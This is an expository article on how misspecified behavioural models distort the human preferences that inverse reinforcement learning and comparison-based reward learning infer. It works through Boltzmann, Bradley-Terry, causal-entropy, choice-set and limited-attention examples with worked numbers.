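# Inferring human preferences when people decide in ways the learner's model cannot represent

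## What does it mean that a learner cannot represent how a person decides?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists infer preferences from purchases and call this revealed preference. Machine learning uses demonstrations, clicks and ratings, and the result is usually a *reward function*, which gives each outcome or step a number that is higher the more the person likes it. To infer these numbers from behaviour, the learner (the program doing the inferring) needs an assumption about how people with given preferences choose, called its *behavioural model*. The way the person actually turns preferences into choices is their *decision rule*. If the behavioural model differs from the decision rule, it is *misspecified*.

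A learner can infer nothing about a person's preferences from their behaviour without some assumption about how they decide. Suppose someone walks from home to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the walker knew it was closed has to conclude that they wanted a stroll, but one that allows for ignorance can conclude from the same walk that they wanted a drink. The example comes from Steinhardt and Evans, who in 2017 set out the problem of misspecification for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want).

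They credited Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with many similar points. Christiano had asked how to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He called this the easy goal inference problem and considered it wide open. The table includes the person's mistakes but doesn't mark them as mistakes. A learner that reproduces it perfectly can therefore imitate the person, but has no guide to doing better than the person does.

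### Rewards, policies and three ways to learn from people

A commuter's trip home can be modelled as a *Markov decision process*. The *state* is where she is and what time it is, the *actions* are to wait, walk or board a bus, and a *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. Her *reward function* might give +10 for arriving and −1 for each minute in the rain. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes her behaviour completely if that behaviour depends only on the current state. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the value of the whole journey is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now.

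Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), a problem Ng and Russell posed in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A household robot might watch somebody grind beans and fill the kettle every morning, and infer that coffee carries a high reward for that person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), stresses the difference between inferring a person's reward and adopting it, because a robot that adopted this one would try to get coffee for itself.

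*Learning from comparisons* is attractive because people can often judge what they cannot easily demonstrate. For example, a chatbot shows its user two replies to the same question, and the user picks one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used pairs of short video clips of behaviour. The human judge could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. They then fitted a reward function that made the recorded preferences likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, uses the same step.

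*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that in ordinary IRL the learner only watches, while the person acts as an expert working alone. In an *assistance game*, the person and the assistant both act, and both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, their two actions and a parameter θ that only the person knows. If they are cooking dinner together, θ might stand for the dish the person has in mind. The assistant scores well only if the right dish comes out, so it has reason to watch and to ask. The person has reason to teach, perhaps by getting out the flour earlier than the recipe requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally defined this game and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

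Assistance games need a behavioural model as much as IRL does. When the person reaches for the flour, the assistant must estimate how probable that action would have been under each possible θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that what the assistant comes to believe depends on the person's entire policy as well as on the action it saw. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without access to the design. They named the need for an accurate model of the human as one of the two main obstacles to making assistance games work at scale.

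### The standard behavioural models

Most IRL algorithms assume one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call standard in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The models' definitions use Q*(s, a), the discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

Under the *optimal* model, the person takes only actions with the highest Q*. If our commuter boards the slower bus even once, that contradicts the model.

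The *Boltzmann-rational* model allows for lapses and makes costly ones rarer:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The constant β sets how reliably the person picks well. Near zero the choice is close to a coin toss, and as β grows the person approaches the optimal model.

In a one-off choice between two options nothing comes afterwards, so Q* is simply the reward. With β = 1 the Boltzmann rule then becomes the *Bradley-Terry* model, the usual assumption in learning from comparisons:

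P(i over j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time. With β = 5, the figure is above 99%. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, much as the gap in Elo points between two chess players predicts who will win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call the formula the binary logit model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical way to train a reward model and recommends it as a useful approximation that often works well.

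The *maximum causal entropy* model changes the person's objective to discounted reward plus a bonus at every step. The bonus is α times the entropy of the choice probabilities, which measures how evenly they spread over the actions. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann rule, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" value in place of Q*. The soft value of a state is α log Σ exp(Q/α), where the ordinary model would use the maximum. Skalse and Abate motivate the model with a train journey in which the route with connections is slightly faster if nothing goes wrong, but someone who knows they make mistakes may prefer the direct train. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the model the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

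The two noisy models look alike but can predict different behaviour in simple situations. Suppose a left turn at a street corner leads to one sandwich shop and a right turn leads to two. The person likes all three shops equally, at a reward of 1 each, and we ignore discounting. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 turns right half the time, because the best lunch in either direction is worth 1. The causal entropy model also gives value to having two shops to vary between. With α = 1, the right-hand street has a soft value of log(e + e), about 1.69, and the left-hand street has a value of 1, so a person who follows this model turns right two times out of three.

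All three models describe someone who pursues a fixed goal more or less well. Even the noisy versions make strong assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would know the value of every action exactly but fail to act on it reliably. That is an odd picture of limited rationality. The same paper studies a person who is still learning to choose well. If the observer assumes only that the person has no regret in the long run (roughly, that their average result catches up with the best they could have done), then in general the observer can recover the preferred action in each state but not how the other actions compare. Under Boltzmann rationality, the paper can bound the error of the whole inferred reward function, which makes the stronger assumption tempting even when the observer doesn't know that it holds.

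### The learner's model and the person's rule

Skalse and Abate reduce the situation to two functions. Write R* for the person's true reward function. The decision rule is a function g that turns preferences into behaviour, so the learner observes the policy g(R*). The learner assumes a different function f. With enough data it settles on a reward function R′ that would have produced the observed behaviour if f were right:

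f(R′) = g(R*).

The model is correct if f and g are the same function and misspecified if they differ. When it is misspecified, the question is how far R′ is from R*.

Suppose the person at the street corner follows the causal entropy model, while the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The learner sees the person turn right two times out of three and split lunches evenly between the two shops there. Under its model, odds of two to one mean a difference in value of log 2, about 0.69. It therefore assigns 1.69 to each shop on the right and 1 to the one on the left (or any other numbers with the same gap). This reward function reproduces every choice probability exactly, but it is wrong because the person has no preference among the shops.

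Here the behaviour lies inside the range of the learner's model, which is all the behaviour that f can produce as the reward function varies. Some reward function fits perfectly, so the learner has no sign that its model is wrong. For the Boltzmann model with unrestricted rewards, this is practically always the case. For any policy π that gives every action some positive probability, applying the Boltzmann rule to Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β gives back π. This Q is the optimal value function if the reward R(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus γ times the expected Q-value of the best action in the next state. Skalse and Abate use this fact to show that the range of the Boltzmann model includes every such policy. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence for the model, because any such policy would have fitted.

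Behaviour lies *outside the range* of a learner's model when no reward function reproduces it. Suppose a diner picks soup over salad 73% of the time, salad over pasta 73% of the time, and pasta over soup 73% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, each of these figures requires a reward difference of 1. The three differences add up to 3, but they would have to add up to 0 because they start and end at soup, so no assignment of rewards to the three dishes fits. Skalse and Abate give a simpler example, in which the learner's model permits only deterministic behaviour but the person's choices vary. They don't specify what the learner does then, since that depends on the algorithm, and their definition of robustness requires that the true decision rule never produce data that the assumed model rules out.

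Whether a person's behaviour falls inside the range the model can represent also depends on the learner. The diner's circle breaks Bradley-Terry because the model assigns soup a single number. If the reward for soup can depend on what else is on offer, the contradiction disappears, because soup can have one number beside salad and another beside pasta. But the resulting six numbers predict nothing about soup beside a dish the diner has never seen. A richer reward function brings behaviour inside the range, but it also removes the misfit that might have exposed the error. Restricting the reward function has the opposite effect, and so can *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences the choice but is missing from the learner's inputs.

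Some mismatches are harmless. If the person chooses with β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1, the learner infers differences in reward that are twice their true size, but it still ranks everything correctly. Skalse and Abate therefore use weaker criteria than R′ = R*, such as whether the two reward functions put all policies in the same order, and they have worked out which mismatches meet that criterion.

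### Noise, scarce data and ambiguity

Random error is one of several problems that can be mistaken for misspecification. The Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry models allow for people sometimes choosing the worse option, so a person who does so exactly as often as the formula predicts fits the model, however erratic they seem. Systematic errors that the model omits are misspecification. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner that watches Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last. The learner assumed that she chose optimally, apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finished on the ninth day, it attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had begun. A learner that also allowed for present bias never became confident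 that she did not care.

Scarce data is a separate problem, which collecting more data solves. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyzes the limit of infinite data, where the only remaining errors come from the model. At the street corner, a learner might not be sure after ten observations that the person turns right more often, but after ten million it is certain of a preference that the person does not have.

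*Partial identifiability*, which is easy to confuse with misspecification, means that several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well even under the correct decision rule. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behaviour if the learner assumes the person acts optimally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not remove the ambiguity. Other kinds of observations, such as the same person's choices in several environments, can reduce it.

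When f and g coincide, f(R*) = g(R*), so the true reward function R* is always among the learner's candidates, though there may be many others. When f and g differ, R* may not be among them. At the street corner, the learner has many candidates, but none in which the three shops are equal. Keeping every candidate protects a cautious learner against ambiguity, though it makes the learner less decisive. It gives no protection if the true reward function has already been excluded.

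Better psychology can make f more accurate, which helps, but Skalse and Abate think a behavioural model with no misspecification cannot be achieved, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Such a model would need a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Christiano has a more basic doubt about whether there is a good answer to what a person would do without the imperfections.

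Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which predictive accuracy cannot settle what a person values. Bob is a long-term smoker who would continue even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in actual circumstances and in a wide range of imagined ones, but the theory that he is addicted and places no value on smoking can predict the same behaviour. People use what they know about addiction to choose between these theories, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this knowledge can easily be written as formal assumptions in a model. They think a standard IRL algorithm would fail to identify Bob's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations, and that an assistant relying on it might well keep offering him cigarettes.

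## What does the learner end up believing when the true decision rule is outside its model?

No set of rewards fits a diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup, but a Bradley-Terry learner will still return one. If the three pairs come up equally often, it gives all three dishes the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. General results in statistics identify which wrong answer a learner reaches when its model is wrong, and they apply to preferences too.

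### The closest fit

Learners often fit rewards by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters θ that make the observed choices most probable. Write f(x | θ) for the probability that the learner's model gives to a choice x. The learner looks for the θ with the highest average log-probability over the n choices it has seen:

(1/n) [log f(x₁ | θ) + … + log f(xₙ | θ)].

The choices really come from some other distribution g. As n grows, the average approaches its expected value under g, which splits into two parts:

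E[log f(x | θ)] = E[log g(x)] − KL(g ‖ f_θ).

The first part does not depend on θ. The second is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, E[log(g(x) / f(x | θ))], which measures how badly the model predicts data drawn from g. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Maximizing the likelihood therefore leads to the θ with the smallest KL divergence. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives this derivation and describes the result as a projection of the true distribution onto the model. The econometrician Halbert White treated the problem rigorously in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). The estimate converges to a well-defined limit, which may not be correct for the parameters the researcher cares about.

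For a choice between two options, suppose the person takes the first with probability p and the learner predicts q. The divergence is then

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If p is 0.5, a prediction of 0.4 increases the expected log loss by only 0.02, but a prediction of 0.01 increases it by 1.61, about eighty times as much. So a learner will give up a good deal of accuracy elsewhere to avoid treating something people often do as nearly impossible.

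When the data contain several kinds of situation, the divergence in each kind counts in proportion to how often that kind occurs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, by Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), derives such a weighted projection for DPO, a common method of training language models on comparisons. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves a Bayesian counterpart for a Bradley-Terry learner whose model may be wrong.

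### A good that arrives later

Suppose a person can take 1 unit now or wait for a good that is worth 4 units to them on arrival. Each step of delay halves the good's value at the moment of choice, and the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule with constant 1. The learner is given the value of the unit and has to infer only θ, the worth of the good. Its model correctly uses the Boltzmann rule but leaves out the effect of delay. The arithmetic is the same whether we treat the halving as a bias or as a legitimate taste for getting things early.

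With a delay of three steps, the good is worth 4 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.5 at the moment of choice. The person takes the unit now with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 0.5))), or 62%. The learner models this probability as 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − θ))), so it infers that θ = 0.5. This estimate fits the person's choices perfectly but is only an eighth of the good's true worth.

With a delay of one step, the good is worth 2 at the moment of choice, and the person takes the immediate unit 27% of the time. The learner infers that θ = 2, which again fits the choices perfectly but is half the good's true worth.

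If the data contain both delays, no value of θ fits. The learner's model has no place for delay, so it must predict the same percentage in both situations. The likelihood is highest when that percentage equals the overall share p of choices in which the person took the unit, which gives

θ = 1 − log(p / (1 − p)).

With an equal mix, p is 45% and θ is 1.22. The table shows how the estimate moves as the mix changes.

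| Share of choices with the three-step delay | How often the person takes the unit now | Inferred worth of the good (true worth 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.22 |
| 10% | 30% | 1.83 |
| 0% | 27% | 2.00 |

No mix of these two delays brings the estimate above 2. With the equal mix, the learner predicts 45% for both delays, but the real figures are 62% and 27%, so somebody who checked each delay separately would see that the model is wrong. Data from a single delay would not reveal the error.

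### More data and more confidence

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every candidate value. After each choice, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that choice under the candidate. The true worth is 4. When every delay is three steps long, the learner's model predicts that someone who values the good at 4 would take the unit now only 5% of the time, but the person takes it 62% of the time. The KL divergence is 1.25 for the candidate 4 and zero for the candidate 0.5, so each choice typically multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5 by e^1.25, or about 3.5. If the odds start even, after ten choices they are more than a quarter of a million to one against 4. A strong prior helps only briefly, since even if the learner starts at a million to one in favour of 4, the odds are level after about eleven choices.

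Robert Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, a large sample confines the posterior (the learner's probabilities after seeing the data) to a set of candidates. This set depends on the model, what the prior allows and the true distribution of the data. If a single candidate has the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, the posterior concentrates on that candidate, and maximum likelihood converges to it too.

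The posterior also narrows at the usual rate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that it approaches a normal distribution around the closest fit, which gets narrower as data accumulate. In our example, after 100 choices with the long delay, the learner is 95% sure that the good is worth between about 0.1 and 0.9. After 10,000 choices, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.54. This narrowing does not reflect the distance to the true value, because the learner measures its uncertainty only against other candidates within the same wrong model.

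The interval can have the wrong width even as a statement about the closest fit. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a learner estimates an average and assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the real figure is 3, the learner's 95% interval contains the right average only about 49% of the time. If the real noise is smaller than assumed, the interval is too wide. Both errors turn up in ordinary data. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Richard Berk and colleagues, 2014) reports a linear regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The standard error that remains valid under a wrong model was 1.8 times the conventional one for the share of industrial property and 0.6 times for median income.

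### The answer depends on which situations the learner saw

The five estimates in the table above are all for the same person, with the same preferences and decision rule. They differ only because whoever collected the data offered long and short delays in different proportions. Under a correct model, offering more short delays might make the estimate more precise, but it would not change the value the estimate converges to.

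In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) use this observation to define a well-specified estimated quantity as one whose value does not depend on which situations the researcher sampled. Otherwise the estimate is a compromise between the values that would suit different situations, as 1.22 is between 0.5 and 2. This affects even researchers who never change their sampling on purpose. Two random samples will contain slightly different situations, so under misspecification their estimates will differ even if the behaviour has no noise.

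A straight line fitted to a curve shows the same thing, and Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* uses it to separate this kind of error from overfitting. Overfitting comes from having too little data for a complicated model, whereas this error can occur with a simple model and unlimited data. If y = x² without noise, the best line through points spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than 0.17 within that range. The best line through points spread evenly between 2 and 3 has a slope of 5. At x = 3, the first line predicts 2.8, but the true value is 9.

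The sample of choices the learner sees can also change the order of the preferences it infers. Suppose the learner watches our diner choose between soup and salad and between salad and pasta, but never between pasta and soup. Rewards of 2 for soup, 1 for salad and 0 for pasta fit these choices perfectly. They imply that the diner would take soup over pasta 88% of the time, but the diner actually takes pasta 73% of the time.

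The same kind of reversal can occur even when people follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, if the learner cannot represent their rewards. Gopalan and colleagues study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The more training raises the probability of a reply, the higher the reward DPO implicitly assigns to it. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible replies, so it cannot express every reward function.

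In their example, three replies have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable number. Changing that number to raise the first reply's implicit reward lowers the second's by the same amount, while the third's stays fixed. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies, people mostly prefer the first, so training raises its reward and lowers that of the second, the best of the three. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and second replies, the model correctly ranks the second highest. When the other two pairs are equally common, the model ranks the first reply above the second once comparisons between the first and third make up about 65% of the total. The example assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, so neither a larger sample nor a better training algorithm would remove the problem.

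### Good predictions and wrong preferences

The preferences a learner infers are a *latent variable*, a part of the model that nobody observes. Steinhardt's main point is that machine learning is very good at predicting observed variables, but this success extends to latent variables only if the model is well specified. Naming a variable "the utility function" does not make it match what the person wants.

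He gives the example of a model fitted to drink purchases. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the records do not include the temperature. The model can compensate in several ways. It can attribute the purchases to something else that coincided with warm weather in the data, or spread its probabilities over a wider range of utilities. It can also move the utilities of different drinks closer together, so that random noise explains why customers switch between them. Each of these can improve its predictions of sales while distorting its estimate of what the customers like.

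A wrong account of someone's preferences can predict their behavior better than a nearly right one. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A learner that infers the goal could be right every day, but if its model of how the work leads to the goal is slightly wrong, it may get more than one day wrong and so predict worse than the first learner.

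Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a learner with the right theory should predict many small details that a learner with the wrong theory would miss, since someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who loves studying. They think this is reasonable, but they point to the history of language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a plain sequence. The tree structure mattered only in uncommon cases, so getting it right improved predictions little. They find it plausible that the same will be true of long-term plans in IRL. This is an argument by analogy, and it leaves open the empirical question of how often the problem arises with human preferences.

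The mistake shows when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the learner that has inferred that the person loves boring work predicts more of the same, but the person takes the shortcut. The same problem arises with our delayed good. The learner that saw only three-step delays inferred that the good is worth 0.5. It fit the data perfectly because 0.5 is exactly how much the person values the good at the moment of choice when it is three steps away. If the good is then offered immediately, the person takes it 95% of the time, while the learner predicts 38%. A system that used the learner's estimate to decide whether to get the good for the person at a price of 1 unit would decide against it, although the person values it at 4.

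A learner with the wrong decision model can sometimes still infer a reward that works in new environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person whose behaviour in every environment fits a single reward function close to the true one, and finds that the learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. A wrong β meets this condition because it rescales the rewards by the same factor in every environment. The delayed good does not meet it. Explaining the behaviour would take a worth of 0.5 at one delay, 2 at another and 4 with no delay, so no single value explains all three.

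Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred value by how well it predicts across a wide range of possible situations, including ones that never occurred. By that standard, 0.5, 1.22 and 2 are all bad answers, even though two of them fit some dataset perfectly. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a model to meet this standard, because the data include only situations that occurred. The test is also limited because the theory that Bob the smoker values smoking would pass it.

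### When several answers fit equally well

So far a single value has fit the data best. Now suppose the learner has the right decision rule, with two unknowns: the worth θ of the good and the factor δ by which each step of delay shrinks it. If every choice involves a three-step delay, the data determine only the product θδ³, which is 0.5. A worth of 4 with a factor of ½ fits, and so do a worth of 0.5 with no discounting and a worth of 32 with a factor of ¼. More three-step choices narrow the learner's beliefs to the curve of pairs that satisfy θδ³ = 0.5, but they don't determine which pair on the curve is true. The prior therefore still affects how belief is spread along the curve, however large the sample. Adding choices with a one-step delay identifies the true pair, because they fix θδ at 2, and only θ = 4 and δ = ½ satisfy both conditions.

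Such ties are normal in IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how large the family of tied rewards is under the maximum causal entropy model. As under the Boltzmann model, the logarithms of the observed choice probabilities give one reward function that fits. Adding rewards and penalties that cancel out over time gives others. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, we could subtract 4.5 from our commuter's reward for the step that takes her to the bus stop and add 5 to her reward for the step after it, without changing her behaviour.

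The tied rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, but can give different ones if either changes. If the city closes the road to the bus stop, the learner still subtracts 4.5 for setting out along it, but the later reward that cancelled this penalty never comes. To choose among the tied rewards, researchers add a condition, such as a reward of zero for doing nothing. This gives a unique answer, but if the behavioural model is wrong, that answer may not be the person's real reward function.

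Ties can also occur between candidates that make different predictions and are equally wrong. Suppose a person is indifferent between tea and coffee and picks each half the time. The learner considers only two theories, that the person picks tea 60% of the time or that they pick coffee 60% of the time. Both have the same KL divergence from the truth. Each extra cup by which one drink leads the count multiplies the learner's odds in favor of that drink's theory by 1.5. After 10,000 choices, a lead of 100 is typical, which gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one for a preference that does not exist. Given enough time, the other drink will take the lead, and the learner will become just as sure of the opposite preference. Berk showed with an example that the posterior under a wrong model need not converge.

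Where the tied candidates make identical predictions, the shape of the model can still favour some over others. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, the economist David Jin (2026) considers a worker trying to explain her stalled career by her ability and her circumstances. In his model, two explanations fit the data perfectly. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances can be anything, or she has some ability and her circumstances cancel it out exactly. The second explanation requires particular values for both ability and circumstances, while the first requires one only for ability.

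A Bayesian learner adds up the probability of all the candidates that fit almost as well as each explanation, and more of these lie around the first. After t observations, the candidates around the first explanation form a strip with a width proportional to 1/√t, while those around the second form a disc with an area proportional to 1/t. The odds in favour of the first explanation therefore grow in proportion to √t, so a hundred times as much data makes them ten times as large. The worker comes to blame herself, although neither explanation ever predicts better than the other. Jin proves that every smooth prior that rules nothing out leads to the same result, and that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which explanation is selected.

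## In which ways are people's decision rules more complex than the models, and what error does each cause?

The person choosing between a unit now and a good later differed from the learner's model only in how delay affected the choice. Real people depart from the standard models in many ways at once, and the direction of the learner's error can depend on which of these its model leaves out.

### Evidence from risky choices

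The largest test of simple choice rules on people used gambles, each described by its payoffs and their probabilities. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) collected choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 different problems, more than thirty times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. The researchers arranged theories of choice in a hierarchy, from restrictive to permissive, and trained neural networks to find the best theory of each kind.

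Expected utility theory gives a payoff x a utility u(x) and values a gamble at the sum of its utilities weighted by their probabilities. Together with the Boltzmann rule, it is very close to what a preference learner usually assumes. With the best u the network could find, expected utility theory predicted the majority's choice in 81.41% of new problems. Prospect theory, which also lets people distort the probabilities, reached 82.33%. The best-fitting class of theories, in which the value of a gamble can depend on the other gamble on offer, reached 84.81%.

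Three percentage points is a modest gain, so expected utility is a fair first approximation to what most people choose. But a better-shaped utility function is unlikely to close the gap, because the network's u already beat every form theorists had proposed, with only a quarter of the data. The simpler theories lack context: Peterson and colleagues got almost all of the improvement (84.15%) from a model that blends two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, with a blend that depends on both gambles.

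Their model also makes an exception when one gamble is better than the other in every outcome. In that case, it predicts that people choose the better gamble a fixed percentage of the time, regardless of the values. If people really choose this way, a Boltzmann learner will infer the same difference in value whether the gamble is better by one dollar or by fifty.

An experiment like this can't measure how wrong the inferred preferences are, because nobody knows the participants' true preferences. Researchers mostly study that error by simulating people whose preferences they have set, or by deriving it mathematically.

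### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shelf also holds a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but she doesn't notice it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes she saw both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives this example and calls the options that a person actually chooses among the *choice set*.

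A Boltzmann learner calculates the probability of a choice by summing over every option in the choice set, including any the person never considered. Suppose a shop sells a flashy pack and a plain one, and a shopper only ever considers the flashy one. The learner compares two hypotheses: she values the flashy pack at 1 more than the plain one, or at 1 less. With β = 1, the first hypothesis gives each purchase of the flashy pack a probability of 73% and the second gives it 27%, so each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7. Starting from even odds, five purchases raise them to 148 to one. If the learner modelled her as considering only the flashy pack, both hypotheses would give each purchase a probability of 1, and no number of purchases would change the odds.

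Freedman and colleagues classify mistakes about the choice set by whether the person considered the best option in either set, and by whether the learner's set is smaller than the person's, larger, or only partly overlapping. They exclude cases in which the person chooses an option missing from the learner's set, because those reveal the mistake immediately. In their simulations, a person demonstrates a route through a grid containing lava. The learner is given the reward for reaching the goal, which is 2, and has to infer the rewards for touching lava and for each step. *Regret* is the reward lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

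| Did the person consider the best option? | The learner's set, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a typical mistake did no harm. The figures in the top two rows cancel because, if the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain.

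The harm is concentrated in the last row, where the worst case had a regret of 24.7. In one example from this class, the person knows only two bad routes and demonstrates the one that touches slightly less lava. The learner's set includes that route, but replaces the other with shorter routes that touch less lava. Because the demonstrated route is the longest in the learner's set and touches the most lava, the learner infers that the person wants to touch lava and prolong the trip, when the person actually wants to avoid lava and keep the trip short.

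If the learner's choice set had also contained the worse route that the person rejected, some of the evidence would have supported the correct preferences. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large choice set. That helps, but their own experiment with a more realistic bias shows that it isn't enough. The person in that experiment considers only routes that end at the goal, because to people the word "goal" suggests an ending. The learner's set has one additional route, which avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. When the person demonstrates a long route through lava, the learner treats the lava-free route as rejected, although the person never considered it. The resulting regret is 0.666, a third of the goal's value.

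The averages in the table come from choice sets that the researchers mostly drew at random, so they don't measure how often each row applies to real people. But shoppers who overlook things are surely common, and both rows with large losses involve overlooking the best option.

### Comparisons made with limited attention

People can also look at both options and miss the difference that matters. Someone comparing two chatbot answers may notice that one is more fluent without checking whether its claims are true. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the person's rule in terms of log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing option i over option j:

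ℓ_ij = η_ij + β_ij (R_i − R_j).

Here R is the reward the person would assign after careful thought. The multiplier β_ij is the amount of attention the person gives this pair, and η_ij is a pull towards one option unrelated to its merits, such as one caused by the order on the screen. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that η is zero and that β is the same for every pair.

When people pay little attention to a comparison, their choices split close to 50–50 even if one option is far better, and a Bradley-Terry learner infers that the two are nearly equal. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", but the model treats both alike. The learner therefore underestimates the importance of differences that are difficult to see. In a chatbot's responses, these could include a subtle falsehood or a plan whose drawbacks appear later.

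If a person pays more attention to some pairs of options than to others, there can be no Bradley-Terry reward that fits their choices, whereas equal attention to every pair would only rescale the rewards. Xing proves that a fitting reward exists exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Our diner's choices among soup, salad and pasta break this condition, since their log odds sum to 3. When the condition holds, we can set one option's reward to zero and find the others by adding up log odds along any path from that option, because all paths give the same answer.

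Attention can break the condition even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, three replies, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If attention multiplies the reward differences by 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.

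A learner that sees the three pairs equally often then assigns about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C. It ranks B first, although A is the best reply and beats both others. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their total wins. In a hundred comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times and B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times. B has more wins because people easily see its advantage over C.

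When choices are not too lopsided, the learner's answer is approximately the set of rewards that minimizes

Σ ρ_ij (ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j))²,

where ρ_ij is the share of comparisons that involve that pair. This splits the log odds into a part that some set of rewards can explain and a circular part, which the learner discards. The split depends on ρ, so here too the answer changes with the choices that the learner sees.

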